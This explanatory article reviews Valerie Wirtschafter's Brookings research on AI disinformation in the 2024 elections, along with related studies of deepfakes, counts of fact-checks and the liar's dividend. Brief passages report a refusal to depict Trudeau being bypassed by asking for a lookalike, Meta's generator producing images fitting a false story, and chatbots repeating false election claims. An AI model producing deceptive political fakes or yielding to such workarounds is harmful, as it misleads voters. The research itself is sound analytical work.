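# Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings analysis of AI disinformation in the 2024 elections

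## What was feared before the 2024 elections, and the first count

A record number of countries, together home to more than 41 percent of the world's population, held elections in 2024. It was the first big election year since generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, reached the general public. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million users. Through 2023, technologists and journalists warned that people would use such software to flood the coming campaigns with disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Valerie Wirtschafter, a political scientist and fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, set out to measure how much AI-made falsehood was actually circulating. Her first figures, which Brookings published in January 2024, were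 low.

Much of the worry concerned deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to depict words nobody said or events that never happened. Cheap fakes are an older kind of misleading media made without AI, such as a speech slowed down so that the speaker sounds drunk, or footage of an old riot reposted as if it were today's. Wirtschafter's figures measure prevalence, the share of a given body of content, such as fact-checked claims, that is AI-generated. Prevalence doesn't establish persuasive effect, the change in beliefs or votes that a piece of content causes, because a rare fake can still change votes, at least in principle, and a common one can change no one's mind.

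### The forecasts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate panel on 16 May 2023 that the use of AI to interfere with elections was a "significant area of concern" and that he was "nervous about it", the broadcaster VOA (2023) reported. Six weeks later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said at a festival in Aspen that the 2024 campaign would be "full, full of false information that anyone can generate", according to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). He also said that every side and every politician would use generative AI to harm opponents. In December the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press reporters Swenson and Fernando (2023), in *As social media guardrails fade and AI deepfakes go mainstream*, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation". He followed this with "I can't prove that", according to the version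 of the story in Fortune (2023).

These warnings rested on the same two premises, that convincing fakes had become cheap to make and that platforms were weakening their safeguards. Schmidt told CNBC that the elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were shrinking the teams that police content, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*. Swenson and Fernando cited a tally by the advocacy group Free Press, which found that X, Meta and YouTube had between them dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation. There was good evidence for both premises, but the forecasters mostly didn't explain why cheap production and weak policing would lead to a flood of fakes, or why a flood would change votes.

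A misuse forecast, in the strict sense, is a prediction that people will use an AI capability to cause a stated harm by a stated time. Altman only expressed concern, which hardly qualifies. Schmidt and Etzioni named a time, but "full" and "tsunami" are not quantities, so no later count could show whether they were right. Etzioni's examples were more definite: a fake of President Biden being rushed to a hospital, or of a candidate saying something the candidate never said, released days before the vote.

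In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, published on 10 January 2024, experts and leaders ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. According to the report's appendix on its method, the Forum surveyed 1,490 people in business, government, academia and civil society between 4 September and 9 October 2023. The 1,312 who answered the severity question scored 34 risks from 1 to 7 for their likely impact, and the Forum averaged the scores. The category covered all false information, whether or not AI was involved. The Forum did not ask respondents to predict whether AI would disrupt the year's elections or how any election would turn out.

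Another question in the survey came closer to a forecast. Respondents chose up to five of 20 risks as the most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53 percent chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second to extreme weather at 66 percent. The 53 percent is the share of respondents who included the item among their choices, so it cannot be read as a probability. The language about elections comes from the Forum's commentary on the survey, in which the Forum warned that the spread of false information "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". Because the Forum wrote "may", no election result could refute the warning. In a companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), the Forum tied the danger to deepfake videos, voice cloning and counterfeit websites.

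### Counting the corrections

Wirtschafter's study, *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, followed later that month. She searched Google News on 23 January and found about 29,200 articles from the previous year that mentioned both generative AI and elections. The fakes themselves were harder to measure because they travel through many channels, the platforms had cut back researchers' access to data, and a good fake is difficult to tell from a real recording. She therefore measured them indirectly, by counting how often the people who correct falsehoods mentioned AI.

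Wirtschafter's first source was Community Notes, the programme on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note under the post once raters find it helpful, and publishes the programme's data. She downloaded the notes on 24 January 2024 and searched their text for a list of terms that included "deepfake", "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" (an image generator), "artificial intelligence", "generated" and some Spanish equivalents. She excluded notes that were not in the Latin alphabet, which made up 2.2 percent of the total. Of more than 300,000 notes from the past year, a little over 1 percent (roughly 3,000, or eight a day) contained one of the terms.

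The second source was PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. It had rated about 1,300 claims false since the launch of ChatGPT, and in 6 percent of them, or about 78 claims in fourteen months, its assessment used a term connected with AI generation. The number of notes mentioning AI had grown over time, and AI had come up regularly in PolitiFact's work, but neither set of data showed what Wirtschafter called an "overwhelming flood". She wrote that even when people badly wanted news and had little of it, recycled or mislabelled pictures and videos had filled the gap.

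Both counts covered every subject, so a note about a fake celebrity photograph counted as much as one about a fake candidate. They also gave an item that ten people saw the same weight as one that reached ten million. The data stopped in January, before most of the year's voters had voted, so the study is useful as a baseline but came too early to test the forecasts for 2024.

### How far off the counts could be

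Wirtschafter cautioned that both figures were probably undercounts, since volunteers and fact-checkers have limited capacity and see only part of what circulates. The number of AI fakes was surely undercounted, but it is less clear that their share was. Fact-checkers who are short of time also miss ordinary falsehoods, and if they miss both kinds in equal proportion, the percentage doesn't change.

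Failing to recognise AI material lowers the count of AI claims but not the total. If PolitiFact's staff correctly rated a quotation or picture false without realising that someone had made it with AI, the claim is among the 1,300 but not among the 78. If they recognised half of the AI items they handled, the true number is 156 and the true share 12 percent. If they recognised a quarter, it is 312 claims and 24 percent. Nobody had measured the recognition rate, and it must have varied with the medium. Fluent text lacks the visual flaws that AI images of the time often had, such as extra fingers or distorted jewellery, and Wirtschafter listed such signs for voters to look out for.

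Errors run the other way as well. A correction may mention AI only to explain that a picture is real. If someone claims that a genuine photograph is AI-generated, PolitiFact will rate the claim false and use the vocabulary of AI in doing so, and a search for that vocabulary will pick up a case in which nobody used AI at all. Some of the search terms were loose, too. "Generated" turns up in sentences about revenue, and "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, is also the postal code for Iowa. Write *f* for the fraction of hits that are false alarms and *r* for the fraction of AI items that checkers recognise. Then

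true share = observed share × (1 − *f*) ÷ *r*

If a third of the hits are false and only half of the AI items are recognised, the 6 percent becomes 8 percent. The two errors partly cancel, but not necessarily in full.

Wirtschafter checked her word list by drawing a random sample of 200 notes that her first pass had marked as unrelated to AI, and found no further terms to add. This suggests the list had no obvious gaps, but 200 is a small sample for something so rare. Zero misses in 200 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 1.5 percent. At that rate, the search would have missed about 4,450 of the roughly 297,000 remaining notes, more than it had found. The check also could not detect cases where a note's author failed to recognize AI content, since such a note would still look unrelated to AI.

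If fact-checkers recognised at least a quarter of the AI content they saw, then at least three in four of the claims that PolitiFact rated false did not involve AI, and "flood" was the wrong word for early 2024. If they recognised only one in ten, AI would have been involved in 60 percent of those claims. A rate that low seems unlikely for the pictures, video and audio of that period, but it is more plausible for text.

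### Five routes to harm

Wirtschafter did not conclude from the low numbers that the danger was imaginary. She listed five threats to elections that predated generative AI and that it could make worse:

1. manufacturing the appearance of consensus on a political issue;
2. making government less responsive to voters;
3. swaying public opinion and deepening divisions;
4. deceiving voters or discouraging them from voting;
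5. undermining trust in the electoral process.

Wirtschafter reasoned that generative AI would make influence operations cheaper to run and harder to detect. An influence operation is an organised attempt, often by a state, to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. In the past it needed several groups working together, perhaps including a "troll farm" of paid posters, and it left traces such as stolen profile photographs, identical messages posted many times and bad grammar. With generative AI, a small team can give every false account its own face and every post its own wording. People can also use it to flood an election office with requests for public records, each phrased a little differently so that staff cannot deal with them in one batch. For the fourth threat, Wirtschafter already had an American example, a robocall in a cloned Biden voice before the New Hampshire primary. She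 thought similar fakes in state and local races would be harder to catch because fewer people are watching.

Her method of counting relies on fact-checkers, who rate claims. They would have little reason to rate a crowd of invented citizens who each voice an ordinary opinion, or a pile of records requests, so the first two of these threats could grow a good deal before either count rose.

### The Slovak clip

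The argument that small amounts of AI content can do damage rested on two cases from 2023. In Slovakia, an audio clip appeared two days before that September's parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. The conversation never took place. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin politician and former justice minister, posted the clip on the messaging service Telegram on 28 September, according to the press-freedom organisation IPI. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, an investigation for the news site VSquare, traced it back to a hidden private account but could trace it no further. The clip reached more people once it moved to Facebook. Experts put its possible audience at up to 100,000.

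Fact-checkers quickly noticed the odd phrasing and unnatural sound. But Slovakia requires the media and politicians to stay silent about an election for the last 48 hours, which made it harder for them to spread the correction. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not audio. Fact-checkers eventually got the post labeled, but the clip kept circulating. The timing and the gap in Meta's policy helped the hoax as much as the quality of the fake did.

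Wirtschafter wrote that the interference had "upended" the election, which goes further than the evidence. There is an estimate of how many people may have heard the clip, but nothing on how many changed their vote. Robert Fico, whom many outside observers described as pro-Russian, won, and some commentators wondered whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) doubted this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, pointing to conditions that had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and to the role of politicians and encrypted messaging apps in spreading it. On their reading, the clip's own effect is hard to separate from these other factors.

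### Melcogate and the liar's dividend

A few days before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings began to circulate in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, appeared to speak crudely about women and offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich dismissed the recordings as fabrications, possibly made with "voices and artificial intelligence", and attacked the journalist who had shared them. Melconian at first kept quiet, then declined to deny them outright, saying, "Even if it were me, what does this say? Nothing." When Wirtschafter wrote in January 2024, nobody had established whether the voice was real.

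If the evidence was real, Bullrich was trying to benefit from what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about deepfakes. Wirtschafter suggested that generative AI might do the most harm in cases where nobody had used it. She added that researchers in her field make the excuse easier to believe when they exaggerate how common deepfakes are.

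In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether the excuse works. They ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal involving an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Some read a transcript, while others, in two of the experiments, watched the video. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response that each participant saw. The politician either stayed silent or claimed that the story was misinformation. The claim either played on general doubt ("you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there", as the researchers put it in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024)) or blamed political opponents.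 Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Politicians gained support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation. Pooled across the experiments, the appeal to doubt raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, effects that political psychologists would call small to medium. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and heard no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed. When the report was a video, the lie made no detectable difference in three of four comparisons. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

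The experiments are solid evidence that the liar's dividend exists, but weaker evidence that AI causes it. The dividend was largest for written stories, which people could invent long before deepfakes existed, and mostly absent for video, where the deepfake excuse ought to matter. In one of the five experiments, claiming misinformation worked better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations and better than a plain denial by 0.06, though the second difference could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues therefore acknowledged that liars today may gain little more than liars always did. However, the excuse may be growing more effective as awareness of deepfakes spreads. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent in the fourth, which was also the only experiment where the excuse worked against video. None of the experiments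 used audio, the medium of both the Slovak clip and Melcogate.

Wirtschafter recommended that AI companies mark what their tools produce and check users who ask for images of candidates, that legislators consider rules on deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and that platforms close gaps like the one in Meta's policy and share what they find with one another. She also wanted better detection tools, access to platform data for outside researchers, and lessons to help voters judge what they see, but she conceded that all these measures together would not solve the problem.

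## Wirtschafter's verdict as the elections passed

Wirtschafter returned to the subject of AI disinformation at least four times as the year's elections went by: on a Brookings podcast on 25 June 2024, in a commentary in early August, in an essay for The Dispatch around the end of that month, and in remarks to a news outlet in mid-October. All four came before the American vote of 5 November, so they contain only her expectations for it. Each time she thought AI had done less harm than people had feared, though her view of the main danger kept changing.

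### June: "an added bonus"

On the Brookings podcast *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?* (2024), Wirtschafter said she had seen "limited evidence of widespread adoption" of AI tools, at least in the United States and some other places. She said people who want to mislead voters don't need these tools, because they can already do it with a real clip taken out of context, and AI is "an added bonus". It mostly removes old obstacles. For example, someone with poor English can use it to write clean spear-phishing emails, which trick particular people into giving up passwords or other data, and to tailor each email to its recipient.

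Wirtschafter's examples from the elections held so far were mixed. In Taiwan, deepfakes were used to try to smear the candidate who went on to win. In India, they showed celebrities and beloved dead figures giving endorsements. In Belarus, which had banned opposition candidates, an AI-generated candidate ran anyway. Wirtschafter counted this as a benefit and pointed out that the candidate could not be imprisoned. Few voters are likely to have believed that a dead man had recorded a new endorsement, so not every use of AI in a campaign should be counted as disinformation.

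Wirtschafter noted that people had quickly debunked the cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire. In January she had worried about local races, and she now added countries without a free press, where no independent journalists can expose a fake. Taiwan was her example of good preparation. She said disinformation had flooded its election campaign, but the country had built a large network of fact-checkers, run national awareness campaigns and worked on public trust in the media.

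In June, Wirtschafter worried most about the liar's dividend. She extended it from politicians to everyone else, who she said now have "permission to deny the truth" whenever it is inconvenient. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues tested only whether politicians gain from crying misinformation, not whether voters use the excuse on their own, and Wirtschafter offered no data on voters either. She advised making people aware of the risk without giving them an "overarching sense of doom".

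She also described how easily users could evade the safeguards on AI tools. An image generator refused to depict Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, but produced what was basically a picture of him when asked for somebody who looked a lot like him. OpenAI was stricter with a tool that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, holding it back for safety testing. Refusals as weak as the Trudeau one can't explain much of the shortage of political fakes, although withholding a product might explain some of it.

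### August: three explanations for a quiet year

By early August, the European Union, Britain and France had elected new legislatures. In *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?* (Brookings, 2024), Wirtschafter found "little evidence" that AI-enabled foreign interference had meaningfully affected any election so far. Far-right populists gained seats in the European Parliament, but monitors identified no "major disinformation incidents". The British campaign was fairly quiet. In France, the National Rally, which she described as Putin's preferred party, lost.

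Wirtschafter inferred the lack of effect mainly from the lack of major incidents, and she cited no study of how people in these countries decided their votes. The elections were also weak tests, partly for reasons she gave. The British race was not very competitive, so interference had little chance of changing the result, and the French campaign may have been too short for false stories to catch on.

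Generative AI turned up more often in spam and scams unrelated to politics. Political uses either made up a small portion of the content that fact-checkers rated false or came from the parties and candidates themselves. AI developers had caught influence operations using their tools for tasks such as faking user engagement, but Wirtschafter thought this work was sloppy and unlikely to shift opinion. She was more alarmed by a handful of deepfakes that had badly damaged the reputations of the individuals they targeted, and she now called this the most likely area of harm.

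She considered three explanations for the calm:

- **Hype.** The threat was never as large as people said, and the talk about it was partly a product of the excitement over AI in general.
- **Hardening.** Governments and civil society had prepared. The European Union's Digital Services Act placed transparency requirements on the largest platforms, fact-checkers worked together across languages, and citizens who had heard so many warnings may have been harder to fool.
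- **Masking.** Russia had become better at hiding its part. Accounts linked to it moved to platforms with less tested moderation, such as TikTok, and passed content through aggregators and fake domains. According to US intelligence, Russia and other states also relied increasingly on commercial firms and on people inside the target country.

Wirtschafter did not choose a single explanation, writing that the answer was probably "a combination of these factors and many others". The evidence could not show which was right, because observers would see little AI disinformation under any of them. If observers saw a hundred fakes, for example, there may have been only a hundred attempts, or a thousand of which defenders stopped nine hundred, or a thousand that all got through but of which observers recognised only one in ten. Wirtschafter knew neither the number of attempts nor the rate of detection,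 so she could not tell these cases apart.

The explanations also overlap. If alarm made voters more careful, the hype helped produce the hardening, and a warning that people act on will look overblown afterwards. But Wirtschafter had said in June that the same alarm helps people deny true things, so its net effect could be good or bad.

Unlike the other two, masking concerns only foreign states, and it need not involve AI. After the election, the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted* (2024) described how Russia had sent money to a Tennessee company that hired American media personalities to spread Kremlin talking points. This is good evidence of masking, but Russia did it through real people.

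### The bot farm

The commentary's main example of a hidden operation that did use AI was a Russian bot farm, a network of automated fake accounts. On 9 July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts. The operators had used AI to invent profiles, many posing as Americans, through which they promoted messages that served the Russian government's aims. The FBI worked with Canadian and Dutch authorities, and X suspended the accounts voluntarily, according to GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm*. The operation had been active since at least 2022.

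Wirtschafter called the network probably "just the tip of the online iceberg". The case shows that an AI-assisted operation could run for at least a year and a half before anyone shut it down, which is evidence for masking. It also fits the first threat on her January list, the manufacture of false consensus. But we can't tell from one discovered network how many others exist. Its 968 accounts are also few for a platform as large as X, and their number is little indication of how many people read them or took them seriously.

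### What Wirtschafter expected of the American vote

Joe Biden left the presidential race in July, and the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris became very close. With a little more than two months of campaigning left, Wirtschafter set out her expectations in *How Generative AI Content Could Influence the U.S. Election*, published in The Dispatch. She expected a steady flow of AI content, most of it "downright comical", like the pictures of Trump and Harris on a romantic beach walk. She also expected Russia and Iran to keep interfering, though their efforts would probably be discoverable. She thought the effect on the outcome would be minimal because misinformation seldom changes minds and is more likely to reinforce what partisans already believe.

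Wirtschafter argued that the danger lay in fakes that move a small number of people to act or to stay home. States and counties run American elections, so every four years the country's attention falls on minor officials in a few swing counties. Few people know what these officials look or sound like, which makes a fake of one harder to spot. AI companies' rules against depicting well-known politicians don't protect an unknown county clerk. She wrote that a fake released before the vote might be a last-minute call from a supposed election worker about a problem at the polling place. She cited a precedent from 2020, when Iranian operatives posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, sent Democratic voters threatening emails that told them to vote for Trump.

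Wirtschafter thought the days after the vote had received too little attention. In 2020, people already inclined to believe the election was stolen took doctored and mislabelled videos as "proof". Threats against election workers followed, and then the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. All of this happened without generative AI, which could now add entirely fabricated evidence. She argued that debunking would come too late, partly because people reason towards the conclusions they prefer and partly because of the "winner-loser gap", the tendency of the losing side to be less satisfied with democracy.

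By 15 October, when she spoke to GZERO Media (2024), her chief worry was fake audio used to affect whether people voted rather than whom they voted for. She also described AI images that had circulated after Hurricane Helene, some used to accuse the Biden administration of neglecting the victims. The images were obviously artificial, but when others pointed this out, the people sharing them shrugged and said they "felt accurate". Labels and detection tools, which Wirtschafter had recommended in January, would have little effect on viewers who already know a picture is fake.

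Most of these expectations, like the World Economic Forum's warning, are only about what "could" happen. They are still easier to check than talk of a tsunami, because Wirtschafter specified the kind of target, the timing and how the harm would occur.

### How the expectations fared

The expectation that AI would do little to persuade voters en masse held up, as far as anyone could see. The Brennan Center, for instance, concluded in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* that the worst-case scenarios had not happened. That conclusion is about visible disruption and leaves open whether AI content moved some votes unnoticed.

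There is less evidence about targeted fakes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* reports that Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed to text messages sent to students in Wisconsin, a swing state, as a targeted use of AI. But one of the most prominent fakes of the campaign's last weeks was aimed at a well-known politician, Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The shortage of local cases is hard to interpret, because Wirtschafter had predicted that local fakes would be the least likely to be discovered.

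The most serious known attempt to disrupt voting on election day was a series of bomb threats, which require no AI. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that, four days after the vote, American officials had not yet confirmed with high confidence whether the Russian government was responsible.

Two years later, a last-minute fake came closer to the kind she feared. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and noted that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its false claims to users. The timing matches her warning, but a Senate nominee is much better known than a county official.

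Fabricated evidence of fraud appeared in 2024, but the best-known examples came before the votes had been counted. One video purported to show a poll worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Trump. Local officials had to rebut it, and it hurt trust in the process, according to the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*. In another, a man posing as a Haitian immigrant said he had voted in two Georgia counties. American officials traced both videos to Russia. Darrell West's *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (Brookings, 2024) also traces the Georgia video there, and Brice's *How election misinformation thrived online during the 2024 presidential race* (2024) covers both. Wirtschafter had been right about the type of content and about the swing counties. But someone with a phone and a few props could have made either video, so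 they don't show that generative AI made the difference.

Mentions of fraud and cheating on social media peaked on election day and fell sharply once Trump had won, according to data from the French company Visibrain in the Jamaica Observer's *Voter fraud disinformation rampant in US election's final sprint* (2024). The drop was especially clear on platforms that cater to conservatives, including Trump's Truth Social, according to researchers cited in The Star's *US election fraud claims go silent after Trump win* (2024). Some left-leaning accounts also claimed fraud, but PolitiFact found far fewer such claims than right-leaning accounts had made after the 2020 election.

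The most successful "proof" of fraud in those days was a chart, whose spread the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public traced in the *Rapid Research Memo November 8*. At about 1:30 on the morning after the election, with many states still counting, a user with 61,000 followers asked how Biden could have received 81 million votes in 2020. About six hours later the website ZeroHedge, which had about two million followers, posted a chart in which Harris trailed Biden's total by 20 million. Seven minutes later, the conservative film-maker Dinesh D'Souza called the missing votes "proof" of fraud in 2020. The gap was largely due to votes that had not yet been counted. The chart took real figures out of context, an old technique that Wirtschafter had said in June made AI unnecessary.

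Wirtschafter's scenario for the aftermath assumed an uncertain or disputed result, but Trump won all seven battleground states and Harris conceded the next day. The R Street Institute said this removed the opportunity and the incentive for further deception. Ethan Porter, who studies misinformation at George Washington University, told the Jamaica Observer that things were "almost certainly quieter" than they would have been after a Trump defeat or a narrow win. So the 2024 election did not test whether fabricated evidence could mobilise the losing side.

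The aftermath suggests that disappointment at losing isn't enough to make people mobilise. Democrats didn't produce anything like the campaign against the 2020 result, and CBS News' *When Trump's victory became clear, online claims of election fraud quieted* noted that no elected officials had cast doubt on the outcome as Trump had done four years earlier. In her August commentary, Wirtschafter wrote that the likelier threat to democracy was a domestic politician who refuses to accept the result. That fits the aftermath better than her essay in The Dispatch does.

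## How other post-election assessments compare

Most of the researchers, journalists and companies who assessed the 2024 elections agreed with Wirtschafter that AI had affected them less than people had feared. Some based this conclusion on collections of individual deepfakes, some on counts of corrections, as she did, and some on older research into how hard voters are to persuade.

### What the fakes would have cost without AI

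Before 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not set off a misinformation apocalypse. They reasoned that the hard part of spreading a falsehood is getting people to see it, and AI only makes falsehoods cheaper to produce. In late 2024 they checked this prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using the 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide. For each case, they judged whether anyone had meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

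Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common use in this group. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. The group also includes chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, so not every use in it was harmless. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that an actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert could have made any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most.

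One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples was the New Hampshire robocall, in which a cloned Biden voice urged people not to vote in the primary. Carr and Köhler (2024) reported in *AI-pocalypse Now* that it reached up to 25,000 voters. Tuquero (2024) reported for PolitiFact in *Not the AI election* that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that by December the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that every voter heard the same recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. They also doubted that it worked, since listeners had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them to stay at home. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, likewise saw little sign that it affected the vote.

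The robocall supports their argument well, because the consultant paid someone to make the recording even though AI was available. But the estimate is for a single item. A thousand different recordings would cost $300,000 without AI, at $300 each, and $1,000 with it, at the magician's price. Wirtschafter's worries about invented crowds of citizens and fakes of little-known county officials depend on such volume, and a collection of 78 separate incidents has little bearing on them.

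Kapoor and Narayanan also cited the News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election and found seven cheap fakes for every AI-generated item. One was a speech by Harris, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. At that ratio, AI accounted for an eighth of the two kinds combined, about twice the 6 percent Wirtschafter found among PolitiFact's false claims, but her total also included falsehoods with no doctored media. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

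### Safeguards and refused requests

Tuquero's review, published in December 2024, drew on interviews with researchers and on PolitiFact's own work during the campaign. The most viral falsehoods were about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines, and people spread them mainly through plain text and out-of-context pictures. Foreign operations hired actors more often than they used AI. Wirtschafter had said much the same in June.

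Tuquero also found politicians trying to benefit from the liar's dividend. Trump falsely said that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornographic forum. Wirtschafter had expected such claims, but these cases don't show how many voters believed them.

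Experts disagreed about whether safeguards had helped, one of Wirtschafter's three explanations for the calm. Daniel Schiff, a co-author of the experiments on the liar's dividend, told Tuquero that bans, detection tools and public warnings had all mattered. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) reached a similar view after interviewing campaign professionals, and warned that the companies' rules were already weakening. Schneier and Sanders thought the AI companies' bans on political use had hardly mattered, because enforcement was poor and people used the tools for politics anyway. PolitiFact's test gives them some support, since Meta's image generator readily made pictures that fitted the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

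*What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024), by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gives one of the few figures on attempted fakes. In the month before the American vote, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Harris and the two vice-presidential candidates. The rejections show that many people wanted such images, but they are weak evidence that safeguards kept fakes out of circulation. Most of these people may have wanted a joke, some may have tried repeatedly, and anyone refused could use another company's tool.

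Clegg also reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during eleven major elections. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) specified that the figure counts ratings by Meta's outside fact-checking partners. The total covers misinformation of every kind, presumably including health scares and celebrity hoaxes, so AI's share of political misinformation was probably higher. If a quarter of the total was political, that share could have been as high as 4 percent. That would still be low, and in line with Wirtschafter's counts, but Meta had an interest in the result and Clegg gave no underlying numbers.

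He added that covert influence networks had made only "incremental" gains from generative AI. Many had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. For instance, the fictitious election videos that American intelligence linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram. A low figure for Facebook and Instagram is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the internet.

### Five percent of the flagged posts on X

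Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, came closest to repeating Wirtschafter's count on X. They collected 91,452 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with Community Notes that users had rated helpful, then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to identify which notes described AI-generated content. It flagged 4,577 posts, or about 5 percent. Wirtschafter had found AI terms in a little over 1 percent of notes, but she searched for keywords, included notes that never earned a helpful rating, and used data that ended in January 2024. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the share of AI-generated content grew.

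Three research assistants then checked 400 of the posts. On average they judged 75 percent of the posts marked as AI to be AI-generated, but also 22 percent of the posts the model had not marked. Applied to the whole collection, those rates would give

0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.22 ≈ 0.25

or a quarter of all posts instead of a twentieth. A quarter is probably far too high. The assistants often disagreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and people who are looking for AI may see it in ordinary pictures. But the calculation shows how much any such figure depends on who does the recognising, which was also the main weakness of Wirtschafter's counts.

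To compare topics, Drolsbach and Pröllochs had the model classify 3,000 misinformation posts on X, half of them AI-generated. Entertainment accounted for 30 percent of the AI-generated posts and 17 percent of the others, while health accounted for 2 percent and 9 percent. Politics made up about the same share of both groups.

AI posts spread somewhat further than other misleading posts, averaging 8 percent more views, 21 percent more reposts and 49 percent more likes. They kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the type of media and the size and age of the account. These figures help answer the question of audience size, which Wirtschafter's counts left open. If 5 percent of the posts each draw 8 percent more views, they receive about 5.4 percent of all views, so the AI share of views in this collection is nearly the same as the AI share of posts. However, the collection drew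 more than 200 billion views, and 5.4 percent of that is over 10 billion.

Some of the study's other conclusions are less well supported. Drolsbach and Pröllochs say AI posts came from smaller accounts, but their own figures show that these accounts had more followers on average, about 951,000 against 586,000 for the others. They also describe AI posts as slightly less believable. GPT-4 Turbo rated the posts, and it put more of the AI posts in the lowest category (32 percent against 30) but also more in the highest (45 percent against 42). No human readers rated believability, and the ratings don't measure whether a post changed anyone's mind.

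### Who passed the deepfakes on

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, followed elections throughout the year. In May it reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British campaign, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Its final report, in November, found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the American race, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

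Sam Stockwell, the report's lead author, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any 2024 election result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). He gave two main reasons: there was little AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

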